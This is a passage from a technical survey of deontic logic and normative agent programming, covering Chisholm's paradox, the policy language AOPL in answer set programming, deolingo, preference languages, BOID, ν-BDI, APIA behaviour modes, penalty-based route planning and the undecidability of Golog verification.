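The SDL versions of the two conditional sentences have different shapes, with the arrow inside O in sentence 2 and outside it in sentence 3. Giving them the same shape removes the contradiction but causes other problems. Suppose we put both arrows inside and write sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t). This now follows from Og alone, because Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any statement beginning "if he doesn't go" is automatically true there. The opposite rule, O(¬g → t), also follows for the same reason. Lines 1 and 2 still yield Ot, so Jones ought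 to tell his neighbours that he is coming even though he is staying at home.

Putting both arrows outside the O turns sentence 2 into g → Ot. This follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go, because an ordinary "if … then" is true whenever its condition is false. "If Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down" follows for the same reason. SDL now derives the sensible O¬t, but it also combines this with Og into O(g ∧ ¬t), an obligation to go without telling anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* article discusses this effect, known as the pragmatic oddity, using the example of a broken promise, where the person ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

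Dropping the no-conflicts axiom does not help much either. Ot and O¬t both still follow from the original four lines, and the rest of SDL then makes everything obligatory, since t and ¬t together imply any statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone in the field now accepts that no combination of a simple "ought" operator and the ordinary "if … then" can express sentence 3, but they disagree about what to use instead.

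### Conditional obligations and exceptions

One replacement is a two-place operator, O(t | g), which means "t is obligatory given g". It is not built from the arrow, so it does not become true merely because g is false. The logic then needs a rule for getting from a conditional obligation to a plain one. Factual detachment derives Ot from O(t | g) and the fact g. Deontic detachment derives Ot from O(t | g) and the obligation Og. Chisholm's contradiction uses both rules, since line 6 depends on what Jones ought to do and line 7 on what he does. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists keeping the two rules separate among the many solutions logicians have proposed.

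An agent can hardly do without factual detachment, because it has to act in the situation it is in. Yet Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) point out in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* that logics that define conditional obligation by ranking worlds from better to worse struggle with this step. The logicians Carmo and Jones instead derive two sorts of obligation, ideal and actual. In the promise example, your ideal obligation is to keep the promise and not apologise, while your actual obligation is to apologise. An objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that nobody can follow both, so it is unclear which sort should guide action.

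Adding time solves some cases. The obligation to help a friend on Friday is in force until Friday has passed, and after that the agent must apologise if it didn't help. But with some contrary-to-duty obligations, both rules apply at the same time. In a well-known example by Prakken and Sergot, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white.

Defeasible rules help with exceptions, which are a different problem. Suppose the regulations also allow a fence if the cottage is by the sea. A seaside fence then breaks no rule, but an inland fence still does and has to be white. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre explain that SDL cannot treat "no fence" as a default with a seaside exception, because new facts never cancel its old conclusions. Answer set programming (ASP) can, as in the chess example. The designer still has to decide whether each "but if" introduces an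 exception or a contrary-to-duty obligation, because English uses the same words for both. If the designer encodes the white-fence rule as an exception, white fences become legal everywhere.

### A policy language for agents

Gelfond and Lobo published the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) in 2008. An AOPL policy sits on top of an action theory. The theory describes what the agent can do, and the policy describes which of those things it may or must do, so the road to L3 could be both open and forbidden. Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, sets out the statements a policy can contain:

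| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| permitted(e) if cond | The agent may do e |
| ¬permitted(e) if cond | The agent may not do e |
| obl(h) if cond | The agent must do h |
| ¬obl(h) if cond | The agent need not do h |
| d: normally … if cond | Any of the above, as a defeasible rule with the label d |
| prefer(d₁, d₂) | Rule d₁ overrides rule d₂ whenever d₁'s condition holds |

Here e is a single action, and h is an action or its negation, so obl(¬e) requires the agent to refrain from e. A rule without "normally" is strict and overrides any defeasible rule that it conflicts with. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026), planning agents can still choose plans that violate a strict prohibition, but those plans incur a penalty.

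The meaning of a policy comes from a translation into ASP. Given a state of the world, a strict rule becomes an ordinary ASP rule. The defeasible rule "d: normally permitted(e) if cond" becomes

permitted(e) ← cond, not ab(d), not ¬permitted(e).

In words, e is permitted if the condition holds, nothing marks rule d as abnormal, and nothing shows that e is forbidden. The statement prefer(d₁, d₂) marks d₂ as abnormal whenever d₁'s condition holds. A policy is consistent if the resulting program has at least one answer set in every physically possible state, and categorical, or unambiguous, if the program has exactly one in each.

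Chisholm's example causes no contradiction in AOPL. We can write it as obl(go), "obl(tell) if on_the_way" and "obl(¬tell) if ¬on_the_way". While Jones stays at home, the program derives that he must go and must not tell. It does not also derive that he must tell, because AOPL has no axiom that derives "must tell" from "must go". But every condition is either true or false in a state, so Jones is also "not on the way" just before he leaves, and the policy forbids him to phone ahead even if he intends to do his duty and go.

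### Three defects in a four-line policy

Inclezan extends an example by Gelfond and Lobo about the military:

1. An officer may not command a mission that they authorised.
2. A colonel may command a mission that they authorised.
3. An observer may never authorise a mission.
4. An officer must command a mission if a superior orders it.

None of the sentences contains the word "normally", so a literal translation makes all four rules strict. For a colonel who authorised the mission, the program then derives both permitted(command) and ¬permitted(command). It has no answer set, and the policy is inconsistent. Gelfond and Lobo avoided this by treating the first two sentences as defaults:

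```
d1: normally ¬permitted(command(C,M)) if authorised(C,M)
d2: normally  permitted(command(C,M)) if colonel(C)
prefer(d2, d1)
```

Inclezan objects that this leaves a knowledge engineer to guess what the policy's author meant, and that such guessing does not scale to large policies.

If the engineer forgets the "prefer" line, each default for the colonel who authorised the mission applies only if the other does not, as with the two rules about whether Dilbert is single. The program therefore has two answer sets, and the colonel may take command in only one of them. The policy is consistent but not categorical, and an agent that asks the solver for a single answer set could get either. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, regard such ambiguity as typically a flaw in the policy, and their planning method assumes that it is absent.

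If a captain has a mission that somebody else authorised, the condition of d1 is false because the captain did not authorise it, and the condition of d2 is false because a captain is not a colonel. The single answer set contains neither permission nor prohibition, so taking command is underspecified, although this is presumably the most ordinary case. Sentence 3 forbids observers to authorise missions, but no rule permits anyone else to, so authorising missions is underspecified too. SDL could not represent such a gap, because it is a theorem of SDL that everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional.

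How much a gap matters depends on how the agent uses the policy. Gelfond and Lobo call an action strongly compliant if the policy entails that it is permitted, and weakly compliant if the policy does not entail that it is forbidden. An agent that requires strong compliance would never authorise a mission, while one that accepts weak compliance treats every oversight by the policy's author as a permission. Under Inclezan's version of the definition, it also treats ambiguous cases as permitted, because a prohibition that appears in only one of two answer sets is not entailed. Tummala and Inclezan read "does not entail" more strictly, as "appears in no answer set", which leaves ambiguous actions outside all their categories.

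Finally, suppose the captain did authorise the mission, and a superior orders the captain to command it. Sentence 4 yields obl(command) and sentence 1 yields ¬permitted(command). The captain will break a rule either way, but the program has exactly one answer set, which contains both statements, so the policy counts as consistent and categorical. AOPL treats "obl" and "permitted" as unrelated words and has no counterpart to SDL's no-conflicts axiom. Tummala and Inclezan give two rules that a designer could add to make "not permitted to do e" and "obliged not to do e" equivalent. The program would then derive both obl(command) and obl(¬command), but these are different atoms, so the solver would still find an answer set.

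### What a solver can find and what it misses

The original translation does little to help locate an inconsistency, because a program without answer sets doesn't show the cause. Inclezan therefore turns each rule into an object with a label, a list of conditions and the English sentence it came from. "Permitted" and "not permitted" become separate facts that can appear in the same answer set, and extra ASP rules identify the policy rules that caused the conflict. For the colonel under the strict translation, the output would include sentences 1 and 2, along with the facts that the officer is a colonel and authorised the mission. For a gap, it would show either that no rule mentions the action or which conditions failed.

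A solver can use this method to detect every defect described so far, as well as a policy that requires an agent both to take an action and to refrain from it. Inclezan ranks clashes between obligations and permissions by urgency. The most urgent is an obligatory action that is also forbidden, the next is a permitted action that the agent must refrain from, and the least urgent is an obligatory action that no permission rule covers. In the military policy, this last warning would appear whenever a superior ordered a captain to command somebody else's mission, so the policy's author would soon see that a general permission is missing.

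The tests are limited to a given action in a given state, so finding no clash for the captain today does not rule out one tomorrow. They also assume that information about the state is complete and that no rule's condition mentions permissions or obligations, which excludes rules such as "if you did something that was not permitted, report it". Finally, each test covers only one action at a time. The person with the choking child has an obligation to meet a friend for lunch and another to drive to the hospital. None of the tests would flag these obligations, because they concern different actions, and the fact that nobody can do both at noon is in the action theory.

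A policy can pass every check and still be wrong. A policy whose single strict rule permits every action has no inconsistencies, ambiguities, gaps or clashes, and neither does one that forbids every action. If the engineer had written prefer(d1, d2) instead of prefer(d2, d1), the policy would still resolve the conflict between the defaults, but colonels would lose the right that sentence 2 gives them.

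The published example contains a mismatch that no such test would catch. Sentence 2 allows colonels to command missions that they authorised, but rule d2 has only the condition colonel(C), so it permits them to command any mission. The rules can also get timing wrong. An agent complies with obl(e) only if it does e in the same state where the obligation holds. If "ordered by a superior" stays true after the officer takes command, the policy requires the officer to take command again at every step. Whether either result is an error depends on what the army wants, which the solver cannot determine from the rules alone.

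### The captain's dilemma in other languages

Other designs have different ways of handling the captain who is required to take command but not permitted to. IMPACT, an agent language from around 2000, has five operators that apply to actions: obligatory, permitted, forbidden, done, and waived, which cancels an obligation. A rule can test the agent's data and the status of other actions. Mascardi and colleagues describe an interpreter that looks for a "feasible status set", a collection of statements about the status of actions that is closed under the agent's rules. In a feasible set, every obligatory action is also done and every action done is also permitted. No action can be both permitted and forbidden, or both obligatory and waived, and the actions together must leave the agent's data in a legal state.

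No feasible set exists for the captain, because an obligatory action must be done, an action that is done must be permitted, and a permitted action cannot be forbidden. The semantics therefore gives the agent no set of actions to carry out. The programmer can prevent this by waiving the obligation for officers who authorised the mission, but only if they foresee the conflict. IMPACT also cannot represent an obligation that is in force but broken. A rule beginning "if the action is obligatory and not done" can never apply in a feasible set, so a contrary-to-duty obligation has to rely on a record of past failures in the agent's data.

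Another weakness of feasible sets is that they can include actions that no rule calls for. IMPACT's designers therefore defined stricter versions. One excludes unnecessary statements, and another follows the same principle as answer sets. The same rules can lead to different behaviour depending on which version the interpreter uses.

The tool deolingo adds obligations and prohibitions to ASP itself. Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, argue that this lets designers add regulations to ASP programs they already have, such as hospital schedules. Other systems run on an ASP solver but have their own input language, including the one that Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, presents. The main innovation in deolingo's logic is a weaker no-conflicts axiom:

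⊥ ← Op, Fp, not p, not ¬p.

It is a contradiction, written ⊥, for an action to be both obligatory and forbidden while nothing is known about whether it happens. Once it is known whether the action happens, one of the two rules has been broken, and the program may contain both the obligation and the prohibition.

This handles Chisholm's example neatly. In deolingo, O(t | g) makes t obligatory if g is true, or if g is obligatory and nothing shows that g is false. Before we know what Jones will do, the program concludes that he ought to go and ought to tell. After we add the fact that he isn't going, "ought not to tell" replaces "ought to tell", and the obligation to go remains, marked as violated. The program can use both kinds of detachment, but never for the same question at the same time. The pragmatic oddity remains, since the logic treats an obligation to go without telling as equivalent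 to separate obligations to go and not to tell.

For the captain, deolingo finds no answer set until we add the fact that the captain took command. It then finds one that contains a violated prohibition. A program that settles every fact will never report a dilemma, so designers can look for dilemmas by running the rules without such facts. The "--weak" option replaces the contradiction with a soft constraint, and the solver then returns an answer set that identifies the disputed action. The tool can also print the chain of English sentences behind a conclusion.

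The weaker axiom can allow odd results. Cabalar and Moar encode the cottage with five rules and the two facts that it is by the sea and has a fence. The seaside permission cancels the default prohibition, and the program derives no obligations. If we delete the fact about the sea, the fence becomes forbidden and the owner must make it white. One rule makes a fence obligatory if a white fence is obligatory, so the program now both forbids the fence and requires it. The solver accepts this because the fence is already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Forrester's example of the same inference in SDL. A man ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. He does kill her, and since killing gently is killing, it follows in SDL that he ought to kill her.

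Deolingo has no built-in way to handle time. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) adds time to the underlying logic, and Cabalar and Moar plan to add it to the tool.

### Rules that depend on what the agent believes

In October 2026 Engesser and Ciabattoni published a logic that allows dilemmas. The captain's order and the prohibition can both be in force without contradiction, whether or not anyone knows what the captain does. An obligation can concern only a simple statement or another rule, and the logic does not extend it to the statement's consequences, which blocks Forrester's inference. Each rule has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of broken rules.

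If each of Chisholm's rules has a weight of 1, going and telling carries no penalty, staying at home in silence carries a penalty of 1, and staying at home after announcing a visit carries a penalty of 2. If Jones is not going to go, keeping quiet has the lowest penalty, which is the right answer. When more rules interact, the designer has to choose the weights carefully.

The logic is "doxastic", meaning that it also represents beliefs. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, a self-driving car ought to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching (weight 1) and must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car knows that an emergency vehicle is behind it but has no information about cyclists. It judges each decision by its worst case, so it stays put, because moving right might break the rule with weight 2 and staying put breaks only the rule with weight 1. If there is in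 fact no cyclist, moving right would have broken neither rule, so the best decision given the car's beliefs differs from the best decision given the facts.

Whether a rule applies can depend on its wording. "Don't move right if you believe a cyclist is there" does not apply to this car, but "don't move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist" does. Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite both rules in terms of beliefs. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. They prove that the two perspectives always agree if everything the agent believes about the facts is correct and its beliefs settle whether each rule exists, whether its condition holds and, apart from the agent's own decisions, whether its content is true. For rules of the first kind, the choice reduces efficiently to a standard optimisation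 problem that existing solvers handle, although Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented this.

Under both the original and the rewritten rules, the car in the example stays in front of the ambulance with an empty lane beside it. The original rules count this as a violation with a weight of 1, while the rewritten rules count it as full compliance. That may be the right verdict on a cautious car, but the ambulance is still blocked. A designer who checks only whether the car obeys the new rules will not learn that better sensors would have let the ambulance through.

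## What they can say about preferences, and how preferences meet obligations

Goals and rules often leave an agent with several acceptable options, or with none that satisfies them all. The designer then has to state what the agent should prefer. Engesser and Ciabattoni's car, for example, would have moved out of the ambulance's way if the designer had swapped the weights of its two rules.

### Three meanings of "preference"

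A preference can rank the states an agent might end up in, such as being at home with or without dinner. It can also rank plans, so a passenger can prefer the train to the bus even though both lead home. Researchers also use "preference" for a priority between rules, such as prefer(d₂, d₁) in the policy language AOPL, which determines which of two conflicting rules applies.

Confusing a rule priority with a ranking of plans can cancel a rule that should apply. In a traffic example by Tummala and Inclezan, one default rule permits a car to drive on when the light is green, and another, which has priority, forbids it to exceed a low speed limit by more than 5 mph. If a designer reversed that priority, every green light would cancel the speeding rule. The car could then speed through the intersection without violating any rule that applies, and a planner that ranks plans by their violations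 would not rank this plan lower for speeding.

### Other things being equal

When people say that they prefer French restaurants to Italian ones, they usually mean "other things being equal". A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a set of statements of this kind. Each one compares two values of a single variable, possibly on condition that other variables have certain values, and everything else stays fixed. Mohajeri Parizi (2024), in *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures*, uses restaurants and meals as an example. A version with two variables could have these statements, where ≻ means "is preferred to":

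- French ≻ Italian
- At a French restaurant: fish ≻ meat
- At an Italian restaurant: meat ≻ fish

Together they put all four outcomes in order:

(French, fish) ≻ (French, meat) ≻ (Italian, meat) ≻ (Italian, fish)

The conditional statements give the first and last steps. The middle step comes from the statement about restaurants, with the dish fixed as meat. This step may surprise a diner who likes French restaurants only for their fish. To avoid it, the diner would have to make the choice of restaurant depend on the dish. But the choice of dish already depends on the restaurant, and the usual definitions exclude circular dependencies.

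Suppose instead that the diner prefers fish everywhere. French fish is still the best outcome and Italian meat is now the worst, but the CP-net no longer ranks French meat against Italian fish, because it contains nothing about whether the restaurant or the dish matters more. An extension called CP-theories lets the designer add that the diner prefers French restaurants regardless of the dish, which ranks French meat above Italian fish. A utility function, which gives every outcome a number, would also make the two comparable. But as Mohajeri Parizi points out, translating people's preferences into such numbers is difficult, which is one reason languages without numbers exist.

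Finding the best outcome in a simple CP-net takes one pass through the variables, such as choosing the best restaurant and then the best dish there. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be much harder.

### Preferences in an AgentSpeak program

An AgentSpeak goal can leave details open. For example, an agent with the goal !go_order(L, M) has to go to some restaurant L and order some meal M. By default, the interpreter uses the first values of L and M that fit. A programmer can write a selection function to choose differently, but then part of the agent's decision-making is outside its program, where readers may miss it.

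Mohajeri Parizi therefore adds preference rules of the form "A >> B :- C" to the agent's beliefs. Such a rule ranks A above B while the agent's beliefs imply C. In one example, the agent is in a French restaurant and chooses between two soups, two main courses and two wines. It prefers fish as the main course at a French restaurant, vegetable soup with fish, and red wine with vegetable soup. Of the eight possible meals, it therefore orders vegetable soup, fish and red wine. If the agent is at home and somebody asks it for a meal with meat, it goes to the Italian restaurant because of another rule, and orders fish soup, meat and white wine.

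The interpreter collects the available options and discards any that is less preferred than another available option. If several remain, it takes the first. If none remains because the preferences conflict, it returns to its default behaviour. This search can miss a preference that follows only indirectly. Suppose the French restaurant has only meat left and the Italian one has only fish. The three statements about restaurants and dishes rank French meat above Italian meat and Italian meat above Italian fish, so French meat should rank above Italian fish. But Italian meat is not available, and no single rule compares French meat with Italian fish directly. The published search therefore treats them as equally good, and the agent may go to the Italian restaurant.

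The agent also chooses a restaurant before it considers the details of the meal. Mohajeri Parizi describes work by Visser and colleagues in which the agent can look further ahead. Designers annotate the goal-plan tree with the effects of plans, and the system passes this information to the other nodes before the agent runs. If the annotations are right, the agent can then compare two plans by what their subgoals will lead to. In 2024, none of the main BDI languages included preferences in the definition of an agent.

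### Preferences about the whole journey

Two plans can pass through different states and still end in the same one. Temporal preferences rank such plans using conditions on the whole sequence of states, written with operators like those of linear temporal logic. For the trip home, a designer might write "always dry" and "eventually at the shop". A plan that violates one of these preferences is less attractive but still counts as a solution, which it would not if they were goals.

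Several planning languages support such conditions. PDDL3, an extension of the planning language PDDL, lets the designer assign a number to each preference. Son and Pontelli's language PP, which they designed for answer set programming (ASP) in 2006, lets the designer rank the conditions instead. Suppose the train keeps the agent dry but doesn't pass the shop, while the bus passes the shop but involves a walk in the rain. The agent prefers the train if "always dry" ranks first, but prefers the bus if the penalty is 2 for getting wet and 3 for missing the shop.

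A temporal condition is either true or false of a plan. One minute of rain violates "always dry" just as an hour does, so once a plan includes any rain, this preference does not favor taking shelter afterward. A designer who wants the agent to stay as dry as possible has to rank plans by their number of wet steps.

### Types of agent in BOID

These languages rank what an agent wants, but an agent with obligations also needs a way to choose between what it wants and what it must do. *The BOID architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) lets the designer set this choice by ranking four sets of rules, which represent beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The agent starts with some facts, applies a rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusion to the facts and repeats until nothing new follows. When two rules conflict, the agent applies the one with higher priority. A planner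 then works out how to bring about the result.

Suppose it is evening, and the agent has promised a colleague to finish a report. It has four rules:

- Obligation: if you promised, stay at the office.
- Obligation: if you stay at the office, set the alarm when you leave.
- Desire: if it is evening, go home.
- Desire: if you go home, cook dinner.

A social agent ranks obligations above desires, so it concludes that it will stay and set the alarm. A selfish agent ranks desires above obligations, so it concludes that it will go home and cook. The rule about the alarm doesn't apply to it because it never concludes that it will stay. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) also describes a "simple-minded" agent, which ranks its existing intentions above both obligations and desires. If it had already decided to go to the gym, it would go. Beliefs usually rank above all three, so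 that the agent doesn't plan to stay in an office that it believes is closed.

According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), the designer fixes the priorities in advance, and a social agent always chooses actions that fulfil its obligations. It would therefore finish a trivial report even if going home mattered a lot. The priorities belong to individual rules, as *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) explains, so a designer could rank the promise to finish the report below the desire to go home. But each such exception makes a label like "social" less informative about the agent. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues say in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* that designers have difficulty understanding how complex sets of BOID rules interact.

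### Putting a price on rules in ν-BDI

Meneguzzi and colleagues' own system, ν-BDI (2015), lets a BDI agent decide which rules to follow by calculating the utility of each plan:

utility = base utility + (norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight) − (norms violated × violation weight)

A norm here is an obligation or a prohibition, and a plan's base utility is the value of achieving the goal with that plan. Before choosing, the agent simulates each plan on its current beliefs, assuming every action succeeds, and counts the norms the plan would fulfil or violate.

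In their example, area 1 is flooding. The agent must close it off, evacuate the people to another area and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and closing off area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. Another norm requires the emergency services to come from nearby, which means areas 2 to 4. The agent has six options. With a base utility of 0 and both weights equal to 1, the results are:

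| Evacuate to | Send help from | Destination safe? | Help from nearby? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | No | No | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends help from area 4, which fulfils both norms. If area 4 has no emergency services to send, four options remain. Three have a utility of 0, including one that evacuates people to the unsafe area. The formula uses a single violation weight for all norms, so it penalises moving people into danger as much as calling in help from slightly too far away.

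The base utility can also outweigh the norms. If area 2 were easier to reach and the designer gave the first option a base utility of 3, the agent would choose it over the fully compliant plan even with area 4 available. Meneguzzi and colleagues want agents to be able to break norms when a goal is important enough, for example to rescue a critically ill survivor. To prevent this, a designer can set the base utilities and the fulfilment weight to 0 and reject any plan with a negative utility.

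The same formula can give an agent partial credit for making amends, by assigning a small positive utility to fulfilling a contrary-to-duty obligation. This utility has to stay small because if reporting damaged goods added more utility than damaging them subtracted, an agent could gain utility by breaking something and reporting it.

### Policies and lasting intentions in APIA

Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, combine AOPL policies with a theory of intentions, which is a set of axioms about how an agent selects a goal, starts a plan, continues it and stops. Agents built on the earlier version of this theory had two ways of treating a policy. They could ignore it, or they could treat forbidden actions as impossible, as the delivery agent does with the road to L3. In APIA, the controller can instead give the agent the goal of achieving something in a way that complies with the policy,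 and choose how strictly to interpret "complies". For permissions, there are six modes:

| Mode | What the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| Paranoid | Only actions that the policy explicitly permits |
| Cautious | Permitted actions if possible, otherwise actions that the policy doesn't cover |
| Subordinate | Anything that the policy doesn't forbid |
| Best effort | Permitted actions if possible, then uncovered ones, then forbidden ones |
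| Subordinate when possible | Forbidden actions only if there is no other way |
| Utilitarian | Anything, because the agent ignores the policy |

A separate setting covers obligations. For example, "permit omissions" lets the agent skip a required action if it has to, but never lets it perform an action it must refrain from.

To break a rule, the agent has to include a special "ignore" action in its plan. In the modes that try to comply, the solver minimises the number of these actions. Meyer and Inclezan also connect permissions with obligations, which AOPL itself does not do. For example, if the rule against commanding a mission one has authorised is a default, a superior's order now overrides it. If that rule and the obligation to follow the order are both strict, the program has no answer set.

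In one example, Alice sets out through a row of rooms to greet Bob. The policy permits greeting people who are not busy, and greeting busy people after knocking. When Alice reaches the room next to Bob's, she sees that he has started working. Her plan doesn't include knocking, so the policy no longer covers its last step. In utilitarian mode, she walks in and greets him anyway. In paranoid or best-effort mode, she makes a new plan and knocks first.

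In a stricter version, Bob is Alice's supervisor and the policy forbids greeting a busy supervisor at all. A paranoid Alice waits until something changes. A best-effort Alice greets him, because no compliant plan achieves her goal. Best-effort mode therefore places even an unimportant goal above every rule. Paranoid mode does the opposite, even in an emergency.

### Safe, normal and risky behaviour

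Harders and Inclezan introduced three simpler modes in 2023. Tummala and Inclezan describe each mode as a ranking of measurements of a plan. In Safe mode, the agent first maximises the percentage of its actions that the policy explicitly permits, and then looks for a short plan. In Normal mode, it gives a short plan priority over that percentage. Both modes exclude forbidden actions. In Risky mode, the agent looks for the shortest plan and ignores the policy, although it does not break rules on purpose.

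Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, apply the modes to a robot that collects gold, silver and iron on a grid of nine locations, under a policy that requires that order. They also require the Safe robot to keep to low-risk locations and the Normal robot to avoid high-risk ones. In one scenario the Safe plan takes 14 steps and the Normal plan 12. The Risky plan takes only 7 because the robot collects the silver first and the gold last.

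A human controller can change the mode while the robot is working. The robot then replans from that point, and the system judges each earlier action by the mode in force when the robot took it. In the same scenario, a robot that switches from Safe to Normal at step 3 and to Risky at step 7 finishes in 10 steps. The robot's plans don't account for possible mode changes. If it can't reach all three metals in its current mode, it collects those it can and waits.

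Rankings like these can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. If every route to the goal includes one action that the policy doesn't cover, an agent in Safe mode can improve its score by adding pointless permitted actions, because that mode ranks the percentage of permitted actions above plan length. Risky mode doesn't distinguish between two equally short plans when one involves slight speeding and the other involves driving through a group of pedestrians.

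### Two routes and their penalties

Tummala and Inclezan therefore extended AOPL with penalties. The statement "penalty(r, p) if cond" gives the agent p penalty points whenever rule r applies and the agent violates it. In the traffic example, rolling past a stop sign adds 2 points, entering a road marked "Do not enter" adds 3, and speeding adds between 1 and 3 depending on how far the agent exceeds the limit. The planner adds up the points for each plan, along with the time it takes.

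In one example, a car has to get from location 6 to location 10. The short route has a "Do not enter" sign, and a school bus has stopped on the long one.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Four roads at 45 or 85 mph | Five roads, mostly at 15 or 25 mph, with a stop for the bus |
| Penalty | 3 for the sign + 4 × 3 for speeding = 15 | 0 |
| Time | 10 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 30 | 15 + 5 + 15 + 2 + 15 + 15 = 67 |

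The planner treats time and penalties as soft constraints with a lexicographic priority. In emergency mode, time ranks first, so the planner chooses the short route, which takes 30 units of time instead of 67. It would compare penalties only if the times were equal. In non-emergency mode, penalties rank first, so it chooses the long route, which has a penalty of 0 instead of 15.

Neither ranking allows a trade-off between time and penalty points. In emergency mode, the car would still choose the short route if the long one took 31 time units, collecting 15 penalty points to save one unit. In non-emergency mode, it would accept any delay to avoid a single point.

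A weighted sum, which Tummala and Inclezan do not use, would allow a trade-off. If one penalty point is worth w time units, the short route costs 30 + 15w and the long route costs 67. The long route, which complies with every rule, wins only if

30 + 15w > 67, that is, w > 37/15 ≈ 2.5.

The short route totals 60 at w = 2 and is chosen, but at w = 3 it totals 75 and is not. The designer therefore has to decide how many units of time a traffic offence is worth. At the value of w where the choice changes, driving past the "Do not enter" sign counts as about 7.4 units, roughly half the time the model assigns to one slow road.

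As an alternative, Tummala and Inclezan suggest setting a maximum time and minimising the penalty within it. With a limit of 67, the car takes the long route. With a limit of 66, only the short one of these two routes is fast enough.

### Who chooses the numbers

In this framework, experts on the domain and on ethics set the penalties, while the agent's controller chooses the mode. An expert can therefore give a rule the highest penalty without knowing whether the controller will rank time above all penalties. Tummala and Inclezan use a three-point penalty scale only as an illustration and plan to work with ethics experts on a better one.

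On the original scale, failing to stop for pedestrians carries a penalty of 3 points, the same as driving past a "Do not enter" sign. Tummala and Inclezan suggest raising this penalty to 50, but that alone would not make the car stop in emergency mode, where saving any time still takes priority over avoiding penalties. They therefore add a constraint that rules out every plan with a 50-point penalty, so the number only marks the rules that the car must never break. For cases where every option harms someone, they suggest replacing the constraint with a soft one that ranks above both time and ordinary penalties.

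Other effects come from how the designer models the world. The agent receives a penalty at every step at which a violation occurs, and driving along one road is one step. If the designer divides a long road into three sections, the total penalty for speeding along it triples, although the drive is the same. The driving time also depends on the number of sections, because the model assigns each section a time based on speed and ignores distance. An ethics expert might approve the penalty for speeding without ever seeing how the map divides the roads.

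Even the outcome of the published example is hard to predict from its numbers. Driving at 85 mph on all four roads of the short route would take 20 time units and incur the same 15 points, so it should beat the emergency plan that takes 30, unless something in the model of the roads rules out that speed. In MaNEA, another system for agents with norms, designers assign numbers to how likely, important and relevant things are, and Meneguzzi and colleagues warn that the combined effect of these numbers may be unpredictable. Their own formula has fewer numbers, but two equal weights were enough to make the safe and unsafe evacuations tie.

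Glaze and Inclezan propose simulation as a remedy. Policymakers would run an agent in different modes, look at its plans and revise the policy if they saw unwanted consequences. Six people tried the prototype on the mining robot and rated their agreement that they understood the plan it generated at an average of 4.5 out of 5. They were judging plans already on the screen, which is easier than predicting how a plan would change if a rule or ranking changed.

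## What theorems say about automatic checking

Simulating an agent in different modes, as Glaze and Inclezan propose, shows policymakers only the scenarios they chose to run. A better tool would take any agent program and any property, and determine in finite time whether every run of the program satisfies the property. Golog programs combine actions with tests, choices and loops, and verifying them is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do this for every program and property. Verification becomes decidable under certain restrictions, but each one rules out something a designer might want to write.

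### Why no algorithm can verify every Golog program

The proof uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing a symbol, and a head positioned at one cell. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many states. It follows rules such as "in state q, on symbol b, write b′, go into state q′ and move right".

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own text, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and halts if the answer is "loops". The algorithm would therefore be wrong about that program.

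Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, show how to write any Turing machine as a Golog program. The tape cells are objects, of which the logic has an unlimited supply. Facts about the current situation record the machine's state, the position of the head and the symbol in each cell. Apart from some bookkeeping about cells already visited, the rule above becomes

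πx. πy. (head(x) ∧ next(x, y) ∧ state_q ∧ symbol_b(x))? ; step(x, y)

The program picks the cell x under the head and the cell y to its right, and tests the state and the symbol. The action "step" then writes b′ in x, moves the head to y and changes the state to q′. The complete program is a loop that chooses an applicable rule each time. It can reach the machine's final state if and only if the machine halts. A tool that could check, for every Golog program, whether it can reach a given state would therefore solve the halting problem.

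Removing the pick operator π does not by itself make verification decidable. In *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*, Zarrieß and Claßen (2016) prove undecidability for programs that never pick an object. Their proof uses machines with two counters, whose halting problem is undecidable. These machines can add one to a counter, subtract one, test for zero, jump and halt. The action theory arranges infinitely many objects in a chain and represents a counter's value by the distance of a marked object from the start. The action "increment" has no arguments, but it marks any object whose predecessor was marked, so it can affect objects that the program never mentions.

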